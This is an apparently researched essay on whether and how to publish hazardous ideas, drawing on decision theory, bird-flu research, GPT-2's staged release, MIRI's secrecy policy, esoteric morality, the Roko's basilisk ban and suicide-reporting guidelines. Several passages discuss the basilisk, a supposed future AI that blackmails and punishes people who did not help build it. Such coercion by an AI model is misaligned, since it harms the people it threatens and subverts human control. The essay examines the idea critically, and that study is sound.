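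The questions about errors and moral rules draw most on two essays Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he argues that people run on "corrupted hardware". Evolution may have shaped them so that seizing power feels like a service to the tribe, even when it mainly benefits the person who seizes it. The feeling is therefore weak evidence that seizing power would help anyone else. Suppose theft would serve the greater good in one situation out of 1,000, and a tempted person recognizes that one but wrongly believes the same of 20 others. She is then right only one of the 21 times she believes she ought to steal.

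*Ethical Injunctions*, reproduced on the website Read the Sequences, adds that some acts usually turn out well but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. Yudkowsky's main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, until the believer finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor. He recommends rules against such acts that hold even when breaking them seems right.

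The all-in bet does badly on these questions. To estimate the chance of winning to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the player would have to watch about 9,600 tosses, and few business ventures have a record that long. She can lose everything if she misjudges the odds, or through ordinary bad luck if she has them exactly right. She can't recover, because she has nothing left to bet, whereas a Kelly bettor who loses ten times in a row still has 82% of her money. Whether the bet breaks a moral rule depends on whose money it is. Anyone who knows she will stake everything at 51% can get her to do so by persuading her that a losing bet has those odds.

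### Applying the checks to refusing threats

A victim can sometimes tell that a blackmailer wants money and would be worse off if he published, but she can rarely tell how well he predicts people. This matters because, in the earlier example, refusing was the better choice only if he was right more than 91% of the time. A mistake could lead to anything from a broken shop window to her death.

If the conditions turn out not to hold, a reader can drop a private resolution to refuse, but she can't drop the public, binding commitment that would deter people. The most effective version of the idea is therefore also the most dangerous to adopt by mistake.

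Declining to pay a blackmailer breaks no ordinary moral rule, unlike the violence that the Zizians' rule of escalation can lead to.

The question about triggers counts against any unconditional refusal. Suppose a colleague wants a woman out of the company and knows that she never gives in to threats. He persuades their manager to tell her that she must apologise to a client or lose her job. She refuses and loses her job, as he wanted. An enemy can steer someone who always refuses almost as easily as someone who always complies, by using a threat to demand the opposite of what he wants.

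A modest policy, such as refusing small demands from people who clearly want money but reconsidering if anyone is in physical danger, does fairly well on the five questions. A rule that covers every threat from anybody, whatever the stakes, does badly on all five once the person following it treats fighting back as part of the rule.

A bad answer is a reason to stop and ask other people, but it doesn't prove the act is wrong. Whistleblowers often break a promise of confidentiality, risk their careers and can't take back what they publish, and some of them are right to publish. Yudkowsky gives the wartime example of Norwegian saboteurs who boarded a civilian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman found them and let them stay because they told him they were fleeing the Gestapo. They sank the ferry without warning him, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky can't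 bring himself to condemn them, although he thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb even if the heavy water had arrived.

The checks have a weakness, because the person answering them will want to act. Yudkowsky considers a reader who accepts everything he has written about corrupted hardware and then redoes the calculation to include that risk. He replies that her reasoning about her own reasoning may be corrupted too. He advises readers to decide before they are really tempted whether their own judgement is better than the rule. A reader can answer the questions early, while she has nothing to gain, or give them to someone who doesn't share her enthusiasm for the idea.

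## Deciding whether and how to publish

A reader can apply the five checks before she acts on an idea, but an author has to decide whether and how to publish it for thousands of readers she will never meet, some of whom won't check anything.

Suppose that readers who use the idea soundly gain *b* each on average, that each reader who misuses it does harm *h* to herself or others, and that a share *m* of readers misuse it. Publishing does more good than harm only if (1 − *m*) × *b* is greater than *m* × *h*, which means that

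*m* < *b* / (*b* + *h*)

As with a single reader's error rate, the limit falls as mistakes become more harmful. If *b* is 1 and *h* is 999, the limit is one reader in 1,000. An argument about refusing threats probably has a low limit, because most of its readers will never face a blackmailer and so gain little from it, while someone who misapplies it could get killed.

The author can't measure *m*, the share of readers who will misuse her idea, in advance. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, she would have to watch about 3,000 readers and see no misuse, and by then the idea would be public. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advises caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain, because underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. This advice needs a limit, since people can imagine some misuse of almost anything.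 An author should at least look for a specific way her idea could cause harm. When nobody can name one, Convergence Analysis suggests the weaker label "potential information hazard".

### What publication adds

Some readers would come across the idea even if the paper were never published. If someone else is going to publish the same result in two years, publishing now brings its benefits and harms forward by two years. This makes the decision less important but doesn't change whether publishing is the right choice.

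The verdict can change if misusers and sound readers are not equally likely to find the idea elsewhere. Suppose *b* is 1 and *h* is 999, and that 90% of misusers would have found the idea without the author, but only 50% of sound readers would. Publishing then adds half of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, and the limit on *m* rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. If the two percentages are swapped, the limit falls to 0.02%.

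Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about biology. If the likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, they probably already know any fact that is easy to discover, so sharing it mostly helps everyone else. If the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, they may be unable to make even an easy discovery themselves. Confused readers of decision theory are closer to the second kind, since hardly anyone who was distressed by Roko's basilisk would have worked it out alone.

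Repeating a public idea can also add to the harm. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately omits citations from one paragraph, arguing that links to known hazards seem harmless individually but together put dangerous details within everyone's reach. Without the citations, readers can't easily check the paragraph.

An author who keeps her work secret also loses criticism that would have helped her find her mistakes. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could copy it, which also left fewer laboratories able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received strains of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make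 it harder to find out how large a risk is.

But criticism doesn't require a large audience. Suppose *b* is 1, *h* is 999 and *m* is 0.2%. Each additional reader then does about 1 unit of net harm on average, so 10,000 readers do about 10,000 units. A dozen expert reviewers would do about 12 units, or less if they are more careful than most readers. They might still find nearly every mistake that the larger audience would.

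### The unilateralist's curse

Often several people know the same thing, and any of them can release it. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an act to be taken too often when any one of several well-meaning people can take it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

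In their model, each person estimates the value of an act, makes a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose that releasing an idea is really worth −1, and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About one person in six will then overestimate it by enough to favour release. The chance that at least one person releases it grows quickly with the number who can:

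| People able to release the idea | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

In the model, the idea is published because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it, even though nobody is selfish or has estimates biased towards publishing.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken reviewer can block a good idea. If the idea is worth +1 and each of five reviewers can veto it, all five approve only 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as another form of the unilateralist's curse.

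One remedy is for people who have the same idea to pool their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This may be impossible if they don't know who else has the idea, and discussing it may itself spread the hazard.

Each person can also require a higher estimate of an idea's value before releasing it alone. Suppose that the values of ideas and the errors in people's estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is then 0.54 if two people can act and 1 if four can. With four people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of releasing an idea worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while an idea worth +1 still has a 94% chance of release.

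The third remedy is for members to follow the group's decision even if they privately disagree, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Letting an arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest, would remove the curse, but a majority vote is more accurate and easier to accept. If five people vote on the idea worth −1, they approve it 3% of the time. People who can't hold a vote can estimate its likely result. American microbiologists used a group procedure in 1974, when they suspended experiments on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the next February could agree on guidelines.

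All these figures assume independent errors. Ten members of one forum who learned decision theory from the same essays may share the same blind spot. If they do, the curse grows more slowly as members are added than it would with independent errors, but their vote is also less reliable.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the result applies to people who act on their first impression. Suppose fifteen people can each write a paper that may be harmful, and each one's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions and the paper is harmful, someone will write it 99% of the time. A more careful person notices that her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, and their silence would suggest that they saw a problem. But if they are silent because they all reasoned the same way, she learns nothing from their silence. One consistent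 solution is for each person with a favourable impression to write the paper with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, and a good one goes unwritten about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so consulting the others is much better than reasoning alone about what they think.

### The case for acting alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that deferring to the group would suppress good work. It cites people who did a great deal of good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already face heavy pressure to conform, from friends, employers and governments, and that another rule favouring conformity would add to it. It says that anyone who opposes an act should argue from its specific harms.

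Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They say it isn't clear that following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, the theorist of blackmail, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak. One answer to this example is that the imaginary vote should include outsiders whom the decision affects. Another is that people remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. The curse could even have done good overall by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

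A group's agreement is also less reliable if its members don't think for themselves. A commenter on the essay imagines that 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from one guru, so acting with the majority means acting on the guru's judgement. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which lets a dissenter argue as hard as she likes while several people still decide whether to publish.

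Waiting for agreement before releasing an idea is reasonable, because nobody can undo the release. But lack of agreement is a poor reason to silence criticism of an idea that people already follow, since waiting then protects whoever spread it first.

### Bird flu, GPT-2 and MIRI

The best-documented dispute over publication concerned H5N1 bird flu, which has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passes between humans. In 2011, the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka each submitted a paper on mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads among people.

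The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, argued over the papers for more than five weeks, in hundreds of emails and over 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November, it recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone make the virus. Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta in September.

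Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, as Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) met again in March to consider revised manuscripts and a classified briefing. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), all its members now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and they voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision.

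The majority thought the revised papers didn't show how to make a virus that was both airborne and highly lethal. They expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did show how to make such a virus. They also doubted that the findings would help existing surveillance much, since the virus might evolve differently in nature. Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the government accepted the board's advice on 20 April.

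Both sides had read the same papers and heard the same briefing, and they still disagreed after deliberating. But they agreed that the government needed a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate use for them, and that it should look for risks of misuse well before a manuscript is ready.

American policy has since moved the main decision from publication to funding. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes rules released in July 2026 that bar federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which can give biological agents harmful new properties. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, interprets the rules as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and welcomes this.

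Others worry about the policy's effect on useful research. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two computer scientists had by then released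 their own model of the same size.

The delay in releasing GPT-2 gave OpenAI time to watch what people did, but it learned little about the full model in the first nine months because few people had it. OpenAI now keeps its most capable models on its own servers and sells access to them. In August 2025, it also released gpt-oss, its first freely downloadable language models since GPT-2, after training a version for misuse to see how dangerous it could become.

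The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, went furthest in withholding its research. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific gain in safety. His main worry was that a better understanding of how to direct an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. He compared two kinds of insight, which may take years to tell apart. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors and does nothing to speed up computers, so it would be safe to spread widely. Probability theory is an example of the other kind, because it was central to the discovery of machine learning even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it.

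Soares also reported that researchers avoided whole lines of thought when they expected to publish, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. He expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outsiders and more trouble attracting researchers and donors. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

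The benefits are hard to check from outside because the evidence is mostly the researchers' own impressions and unpublished work. MIRI has since changed its priorities. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes its move towards policy and public outreach, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers on the dangers of AI.

### Why redaction doesn't work for misreading

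In 2011, the NSABB wanted to publish the conclusions of research on bird flu but withhold the details. This makes sense when the danger is in the details. People could be warned that H5N1 could become airborne among mammals without being given the list of mutations, which might help someone produce such a virus. The details of an argument in decision theory, however, include the conditions that limit its use. A redacted version would state that rational agents refuse threats without explaining when, and confused readers already make the mistake of ignoring those conditions.

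Screening for technical danger can also miss this kind of hazard. Soares listed FDT among MIRI's published achievements and remarked that machine learning researchers had no practical use for it. The remark was a fair reason to think FDT wouldn't speed up AI, but it didn't address what a reader might do with the theory when a police officer stops her car.

The argument for warning people applies better to decision theory. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, had produced a virus that killed vaccinated mice. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought it safer to publish, largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Confused readers of decision theory also mean well and don't see a danger, so an account of their typical mistakes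 could help them.

Staged release is harder to use in decision theory. OpenAI could release a smaller GPT-2 first, but a short argument has no smaller version, so an author can only limit who sees it at first. Those early readers may also be unrepresentative. If fifty philosophers read an argument about acausal blackmail without distress, that is little evidence of how an anxious teenager who finds it online will react.

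### Between silence and full release

Private review is the easiest step short of publication: the author sends the draft to a few people and agrees beforehand to take their objections seriously. If readers might misuse the idea, the reviewers shouldn't all be decision theorists. A therapist or someone who has left a high-pressure group may be better than a colleague at predicting how a frightened or isolated reader would take the idea. At least one reviewer should think the theory is wrong, since people who share the author's assumptions may not notice when an argument depends on them.

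Delaying publication helps if something useful will happen in the meantime. An author might wait six months for a critic to finish a reply, so that readers see both together. Without such a plan, waiting only postpones the decision. Soares accepted that holding results back gives others less time to build on them and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering them.

Limited circulation still gets the author some criticism and reduces the number of people who could misuse the idea. It works worst for ideas short enough to repeat in conversation, because a recipient can leak one without meaning to. Suppose an author gives the idea to twenty people, and each has a 5% chance of passing it on in a year. If they act independently, the chance that all twenty keep it to themselves for the year is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. People who hear it second-hand may get only the conclusion, so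 the author should write a full version, including the conditions under which the idea holds, before she shows it to anyone.

She can also publish and write in a way that makes misuse less likely. She can start by putting the conditions in the same sentence as the conclusion. "Refuse if he chose you because he expected you to pay, and would lose by carrying out the threat" is longer and clumsier than "Never give in to threats", but someone who remembers only half of it still remembers that there was a condition. People who see the conclusion in a quotation won't see a warning that comes twenty pages later.

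An author can also reduce misuse by working through a case where the rule fails, in as much detail as the case where it succeeds. If a paper on blackmail also calculates what happens to someone who resists a lawful arrest, readers can see the answer change. The author can state how accurate the blackmailer's predictions must be for the argument to hold, and how much harm a mistake would do. These details matter most in puzzles, because puzzles stipulate facts that nobody could know in real life.

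The tone of a paper can also create what Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, in which the way an idea is presented sets off harmful mental states that a dry account would not. An author can explain acausal blackmail with an example in which a program tries to extort money from Alice, without telling readers that they are now in danger. Plain wording keeps the logic intact, though it won't protect everyone.

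These methods can matter more than the choice between secrecy and release. With *b* at 1 and *h* at 999, publishing does about 1 unit of net harm per reader if 0.2% of readers misuse the idea, but about half a unit of net good if clearer writing cuts that share to 0.05%. Nobody seems to have measured whether clearer writing has anything like this effect. An author could run a small test by giving the draft to twenty people outside the field and asking them a week later when the rule doesn't apply. If most remember only the slogan, she should rewrite the draft. The test measures what people remember, which may differ from what they would do under pressure.

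Stating the conditions under which an idea holds does little to stop people who want to use it against others, since a bully doesn't care whether his threat is a fair use of game theory. A clear account of what makes threats work could even help him, but it also helps the people he threatens, who can learn to recognise a staged commitment and check whether he would really lose by backing down.

### Esoteric morality

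Some philosophers go further and ask whether it can be right to keep a true theory of conduct from most people. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it could. He argued that a utilitarian may do, or privately recommend, an act that does good only as long as few people know about it, even though it would be wrong to recommend it openly. For example, passing a desperate student who has narrowly failed could do some good if nobody ever hears of it, but grades would mean less if every teacher announced such a policy. Sidgwick also thought the view that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay comparatively secret.

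In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi defines an esoteric theory more exactly as one whose truth would give some people sufficient reason, by the theory's own standard, not to believe it and rely on it when they deliberate. This is close to the idea of a self-effacing theory, but it stresses that different people may have reason to believe different things.

Many philosophers reject such theories. John Rawls held that principles of justice must be ones everybody could accept in public, knowing that others accept them too. This publicity condition rules out any principle that works only if most people don't know about it. Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He had in mind an elite that manages everyone else by standards it doesn't share with them. People deceived in this way can't object to the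 reasoning, and the elite has nobody to tell it when it is wrong.

In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick by arguing that if consequences determine what is right, and publicity changes the consequences, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong in the open. A critic who accepts consequentialism can't dismiss this merely because it is unattractive. But as *Publicity in morality* notes, De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that consequentialists have strong reasons to support transparency and avoid esoteric morality in most circumstances.

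Once an author has defended secrecy in print and argued that misleading people can be right, readers have less reason to take his word. In Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer came to recommend giving about 10% of one's income to charity, much less than utilitarianism seems to require. Caplan suspects that Singer hides his real view because it would put people off. A more innocent explanation is that a modest target may simply raise more money.

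The problem also arises for ordinary claims about how much difference one person makes. Many people think that no individual's emissions are enough to cause any climate harm. If so, those emissions don't seem wrong under act consequentialism. *Climate esoteric morality and the problem of inconsequentialism* (Voiron and Puumala, 2025) examines whether Sidgwick's approach could help. In the Canadian voting experiment, turnout fell after students heard how unlikely one vote is to matter, which suggests why someone might want to keep such arguments quiet.

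FDT could be esoteric in something like Cholbi's sense. If it is correct, but an error-prone reader would get worse results by trying to apply it, then its own standard of good results counts against her relying on it. No one has to deceive her about this, because a defender of FDT can say on the first page that most people will do better with a few simple rules, and explain why. The reader can then check the explanation, which Williams's colonial subjects could not do.

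Holding back a paper also differs from teaching people something false because an author can do it openly. If she keeps an argument private for a year, she can publish her rule for doing so, as MIRI did in 2018, so that others can criticise the rule without seeing the argument. They still can't tell whether she applies it honestly, so she would need to show the argument to at least one outsider who is free to say in public that she should release it.

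## Responding once an idea has spread or done harm

Nobody can take back an idea once it is public, but people who think it is dangerous can still affect how many others come across it and what else those readers hear about it. The best-documented attempt to contain an idea from decision theory began when Roko posted his argument that a future AI might punish people for not helping to create it.

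### The ban on Less Wrong

Roko posted on 23 July 2010. Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, which the Alignment Forum, a related AI safety research site, reproduces in its account of the episode. He called Roko an idiot and told readers in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He said he was banning the post because it might give people horrible nightmares and give a distant superintelligence a motive to carry out its threats. He doubted that people who thought about such superintelligences knew enough to create that motive, but he also wrote, "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought." He then deleted the post and the discussion beneath it, and banned the topic.

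Someone who saw only this comment could easily conclude that Yudkowsky thought the argument worked. A few months later, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about the affair to RationalWiki's article on Less Wrong. The editor wrote that the forum's leaders were deleting an idea so horrible that merely knowing about it made it more likely to come true, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The topic later got its own article.

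Press interest peaked in 2014, when Slate ran an article called "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk. Yudkowsky explained himself on Reddit that August. The ban lasted about five years. Bensinger announced its end in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* and directed readers to a new page on Less Wrong's wiki.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

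On Reddit, Yudkowsky repeated that he was worried about unknown variants of the argument, not Roko's own version. He thought such ideas could not benefit anyone, but could harm the people who learned them if a variant worked. Even a tiny chance of harm was therefore a reason not to post them, so he considered the argument's plausibility irrelevant. He compared Roko to the villains who spray-paint a mind-destroying image on walls in the science fiction story that gave such ideas the name "basilisk".

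Yudkowsky admitted that he had been foolish to yell at Roko and that he should have said at length that he didn't believe the argument. But he stood by the rule behind the deletion, and still held that experts should never discuss such hazards in public, even to explain why a particular hazard fails.

The claim that exposure to an idea has no upside is a good argument against posting it. But a moderator acts after the idea is posted, so she has to compare how many people will see it if she leaves it up with how many will see it if she removes it. Suppose 2,000 people would have read Roko's post over the years, and the ban brought the idea to 200,000. If exposure can only do harm, the ban did a hundred times as much harm as leaving the post up would have done.

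Exposure to Roko's argument also had some upside. He meant it as an objection to a particular AI design, and seeing others refute it could help people who were already frightened.

Bensinger thinks the ban was a bad strategy whether or not the argument could have been repaired. If Yudkowsky thought it could, he shouldn't have scolded Roko publicly. If he thought it couldn't, the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

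### How critics became the main source

The ban also applied to people who wanted to defend Less Wrong. For several years, members could not explain on their own forum what Roko had argued, or that most people who replied had rejected it. RationalWiki was the main source on both points, and other writers repeated its mistake about what Roko wanted.

According to the Alignment Forum, none of the sources that described Less Wrong's users as seriously worried cited any evidence except the moderation. The ban was therefore the main evidence that members believed the argument, and it also made better evidence hard to collect. The 2016 survey in which 5% of respondents called the argument correct was conducted after the ban had ended.

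When Yudkowsky deleted the post from Less Wrong, he also deleted the original rebuttals, so frightened readers could no longer find them there. Some of these readers wrote to RationalWiki for help.

### Does suppression usually backfire?

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued over a photograph of her house. In another well-known case, a French intelligence agency reportedly asked for part of an online encyclopedia article to be removed, and the article then became the most-viewed page on the site.

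The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains the effect in The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018). People dislike censorship, and when they can see it, they infer the government has something to hide. But she thinks less visible methods work well, because most internet users are impatient. A government can greatly change what they read by making some pages slightly harder to reach or by flooding them with other material.

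Roberts and Will Hobbs studied what happened when the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. They collected 419,279 posts from that September and October tagged with locations in mainland China. The number of people in their sample who posted each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53% who remained could reach the site only through software that gets around the block. One such program rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth.

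This software also gave people access to sites that the government had blocked for years. On the day of the Instagram block, the rate at which people in mainland China created Twitter accounts rose by more than 600%. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where the block didn't apply, so the protests alone probably don't explain the rise.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Unlike in the Streisand effect, the block did not make Instagram itself more popular, and nearly half of its users left. They expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, the blocked site is hard to replace, and people are unlikely to be punished for evading it. They don't conclude that censorship generally fails, since they roughly estimate that before the block, the share of internet users on Twitter was about 65 times as high in Hong Kong as on the mainland.

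Less Wrong's ban on discussing the basilisk was also sudden, and people could still discuss it elsewhere. Those who went to RationalWiki to read about the basilisk found other criticisms of Less Wrong there. This resembles a gateway effect, though nobody seems to have measured it.

A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that famous failures are a poor guide to how often suppression works, because people rarely hear about the successes. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 posts and only ten of the removals backfire. If outsiders hear about nine of the failures and ten of the 990 successes, they will think that removal fails nearly half the time. The commenter said that a program on one Reddit forum had deleted every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Another user doubted that active members could miss such things for long. The basilisk is one of the failures people heard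 about, so it shows that a ban can backfire badly but is little help in estimating how often this happens.

### Restraint in reporting suicide

Research on media coverage of suicide gives better evidence on whether restraint can prevent harm. Some reports lead to further suicides, a pattern researchers call the Werther effect. Niederkrotenthaler (2020) estimated its size by combining earlier studies. According to Thompson Health's *Celebrity suicides spawn copycat tragedies, study shows*, suicides rose by 8% to 18% in the two months after coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When reports described the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.

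Other reviewers have found less consistent results. National Elf Service's *Media reporting of suicide* mentions a 2005 review of 55 studies, only 36% of which found an apparent effect. Some journalists have argued that the evidence is too weak to justify changing how they report suicide.

The most striking case for restraint comes from Vienna, where suicides on the subway had been rising since 1984. In mid-1987, the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and began asking newspapers to report less about such deaths, or nothing at all. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports that suicides and attempts on the subway fell from 19 in the first half of that year to three in the second. Suicides then stayed about 75% lower for five years.

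If the underlying rate had stayed the same and the incidents had been independent, the chance of three or fewer of the 22 falling in the second half would have been about 1 in 2,300. This overstates the certainty, because imitated suicides are not independent. People are also most likely to intervene when numbers are unusually high, and such numbers often fall anyway. One of the Vienna studies found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports, which counts against the explanation. According to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, Vienna is the only site of this kind where researchers have studied reporting guidelines, so no one has repeated the test at another.

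*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, media items were 33% more likely to leave out the method and 56% more likely to give accurate information about suicide and its prevention. Journalists showed no more restraint than before in using photographs and recordings. Only three of the studies counted deaths, and their combined estimate was 3% fewer suicides, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% fewer to 11% more.

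Austria had the largest fall of the three, and the effect was clearest in regions where newspapers worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. The Canadian guidelines had less effect, perhaps because some journalists there opposed them. Several of the reviewers had also worked on the original studies. All the studies compared periods before and after the guidelines, so other changes could explain the differences, and the evidence that guidelines save lives is weaker than the evidence that they change reporting.

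Under suicide-reporting guidelines, journalists can still discuss suicide, but they should omit details that others might copy and include information about where to find help and how people have got through a crisis. Journalists also know these rules before they write, whereas Yudkowsky announced his ban after Roko had posted.

Similar advice might work for frightening thought experiments. A writer could explain the basilisk together with its main flaw, and avoid headlines like Slate's or addressing the reader as a possible victim. Nobody has tested this, and worry about a future AI may not spread the way suicide does.

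### Five possible responses

| Response | What it assumes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No response | The idea will fade, or its flaws are obvious | People who believe it never hear an objection |
| Removal | Few copies exist and few people will notice | The removal publicises the idea and hides the rebuttals |
| Public correction | The people at risk will read it and trust it | The correction introduces the idea to newcomers |
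| Warning about a person or group | The danger comes from particular people | The warning harms innocent people or advertises the group |
| Help for a distressed reader | Her distress is the main harm | People who use the idea against others carry on |

Bostrom's remark that the best response is often no response fits the first days after Roko's post, when other users were already rejecting it. Silence is a worse choice once people are acting on an idea, because it leaves only the idea's enthusiasts to explain it.

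Removal makes most sense when the danger lies in a detail, such as someone's home address, since people can still read and criticize the argument without it. Quiet removal attracts less attention than a public ban, but users can't object to a deletion they don't know about. A forum can limit this problem by publishing its rule for removals and telling the author privately when it has removed something. It can also keep one page with the best objections to the idea.

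Whether a correction helps depends on who reads it. Suppose 1,000 people have heard an idea and 60 of them are worried. A good correction calms 30 of the 60, but it also reaches 10,000 people who had never heard of the idea, and 100 of them start to worry. If the writer had posted it only where the original 1,000 would see it, she would have calmed the 30 without upsetting anyone else. By 2014, the basilisk was famous and a correction would upset fewer newcomers, so the case for the ban had become weaker.

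Another reason for caution is Yudkowsky's fear that explaining a flaw could help someone repair it. This reason is stronger in fields such as weapons research, where correcting a mistake can be enough to make something work. In decision theory, people who misuse an idea have often missed a flaw that others already know about.

Refutations often calm a frightened reader only briefly, so she may need something other than a better argument. A friend can ask how she is sleeping and encourage her to see a therapist without first deciding whether a future AI could blackmail anyone. If she might hurt herself, she needs urgent professional help.

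### The community and the Zizians

People in the rationalist community responded to the Zizians with exclusion, warnings and eventually open discussion. Organisers kept LaSota and people close to her out of events. They could do this quickly, on less evidence than a court would need, and it protected those who attended. But it did little for anyone who met the group elsewhere. Exclusion can also cut people off from those who would argue with them, and it may have added to LaSota's existing grievances against CFAR. Nobody can tell whether she would have behaved differently if the organisers had kept inviting her.

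The warning site, written under the pseudonym Mojave, could reach strangers. Mojave told AI risk researchers in particular that LaSota approached them with offers of "mental tech", and listed which sections to read before getting involved. The site also explained the group's private vocabulary so that potential recruits could recognise it.

Some people criticised the warnings for coming too late. Mojave's was too late for the people who had joined by the 2019 protest, but it probably appeared before the attack on Lind in 2022. Mojave wrote it to warn potential recruits about manipulation. A landlord or a border agent had no reason to read it and would not have learned from it to expect violence.

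An earlier prediction of violence would have been hard to justify. Suppose one unusual group in 1,000 becomes violent, and observers flag 90% of the dangerous groups but also 5% of the harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged groups would be dangerous. A warning that describes what people have done, such as pressing recruits to leave their partners, is safer than one that predicts what they will do.

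Another criticism is that the warnings spread the group's ideas. Mojave describes the group's doctrines at length and quotes from LaSota's blog, which a curious reader could then look up. Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing Lind, seems to have known LaSota mainly from that blog, though nothing suggests that a warning led him to it. Mojave also gives step-by-step instructions for a sleep technique that LaSota is said to have shared only with followers. Publishing a secret can make it less appealing, but Mojave, citing an unnamed person, connects this technique to a suicide. The guidelines on reporting suicide suggest that it would be better to say the technique exists and is dangerous, without giving the steps.

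A pseudonym protects the writer from retaliation but makes the accusations harder to assess. Mojave claims that LaSota sought out transgender recruits. The claim might help someone recognise an attempt to recruit them, but it could make readers suspicious of transgender people who have nothing to do with the group.

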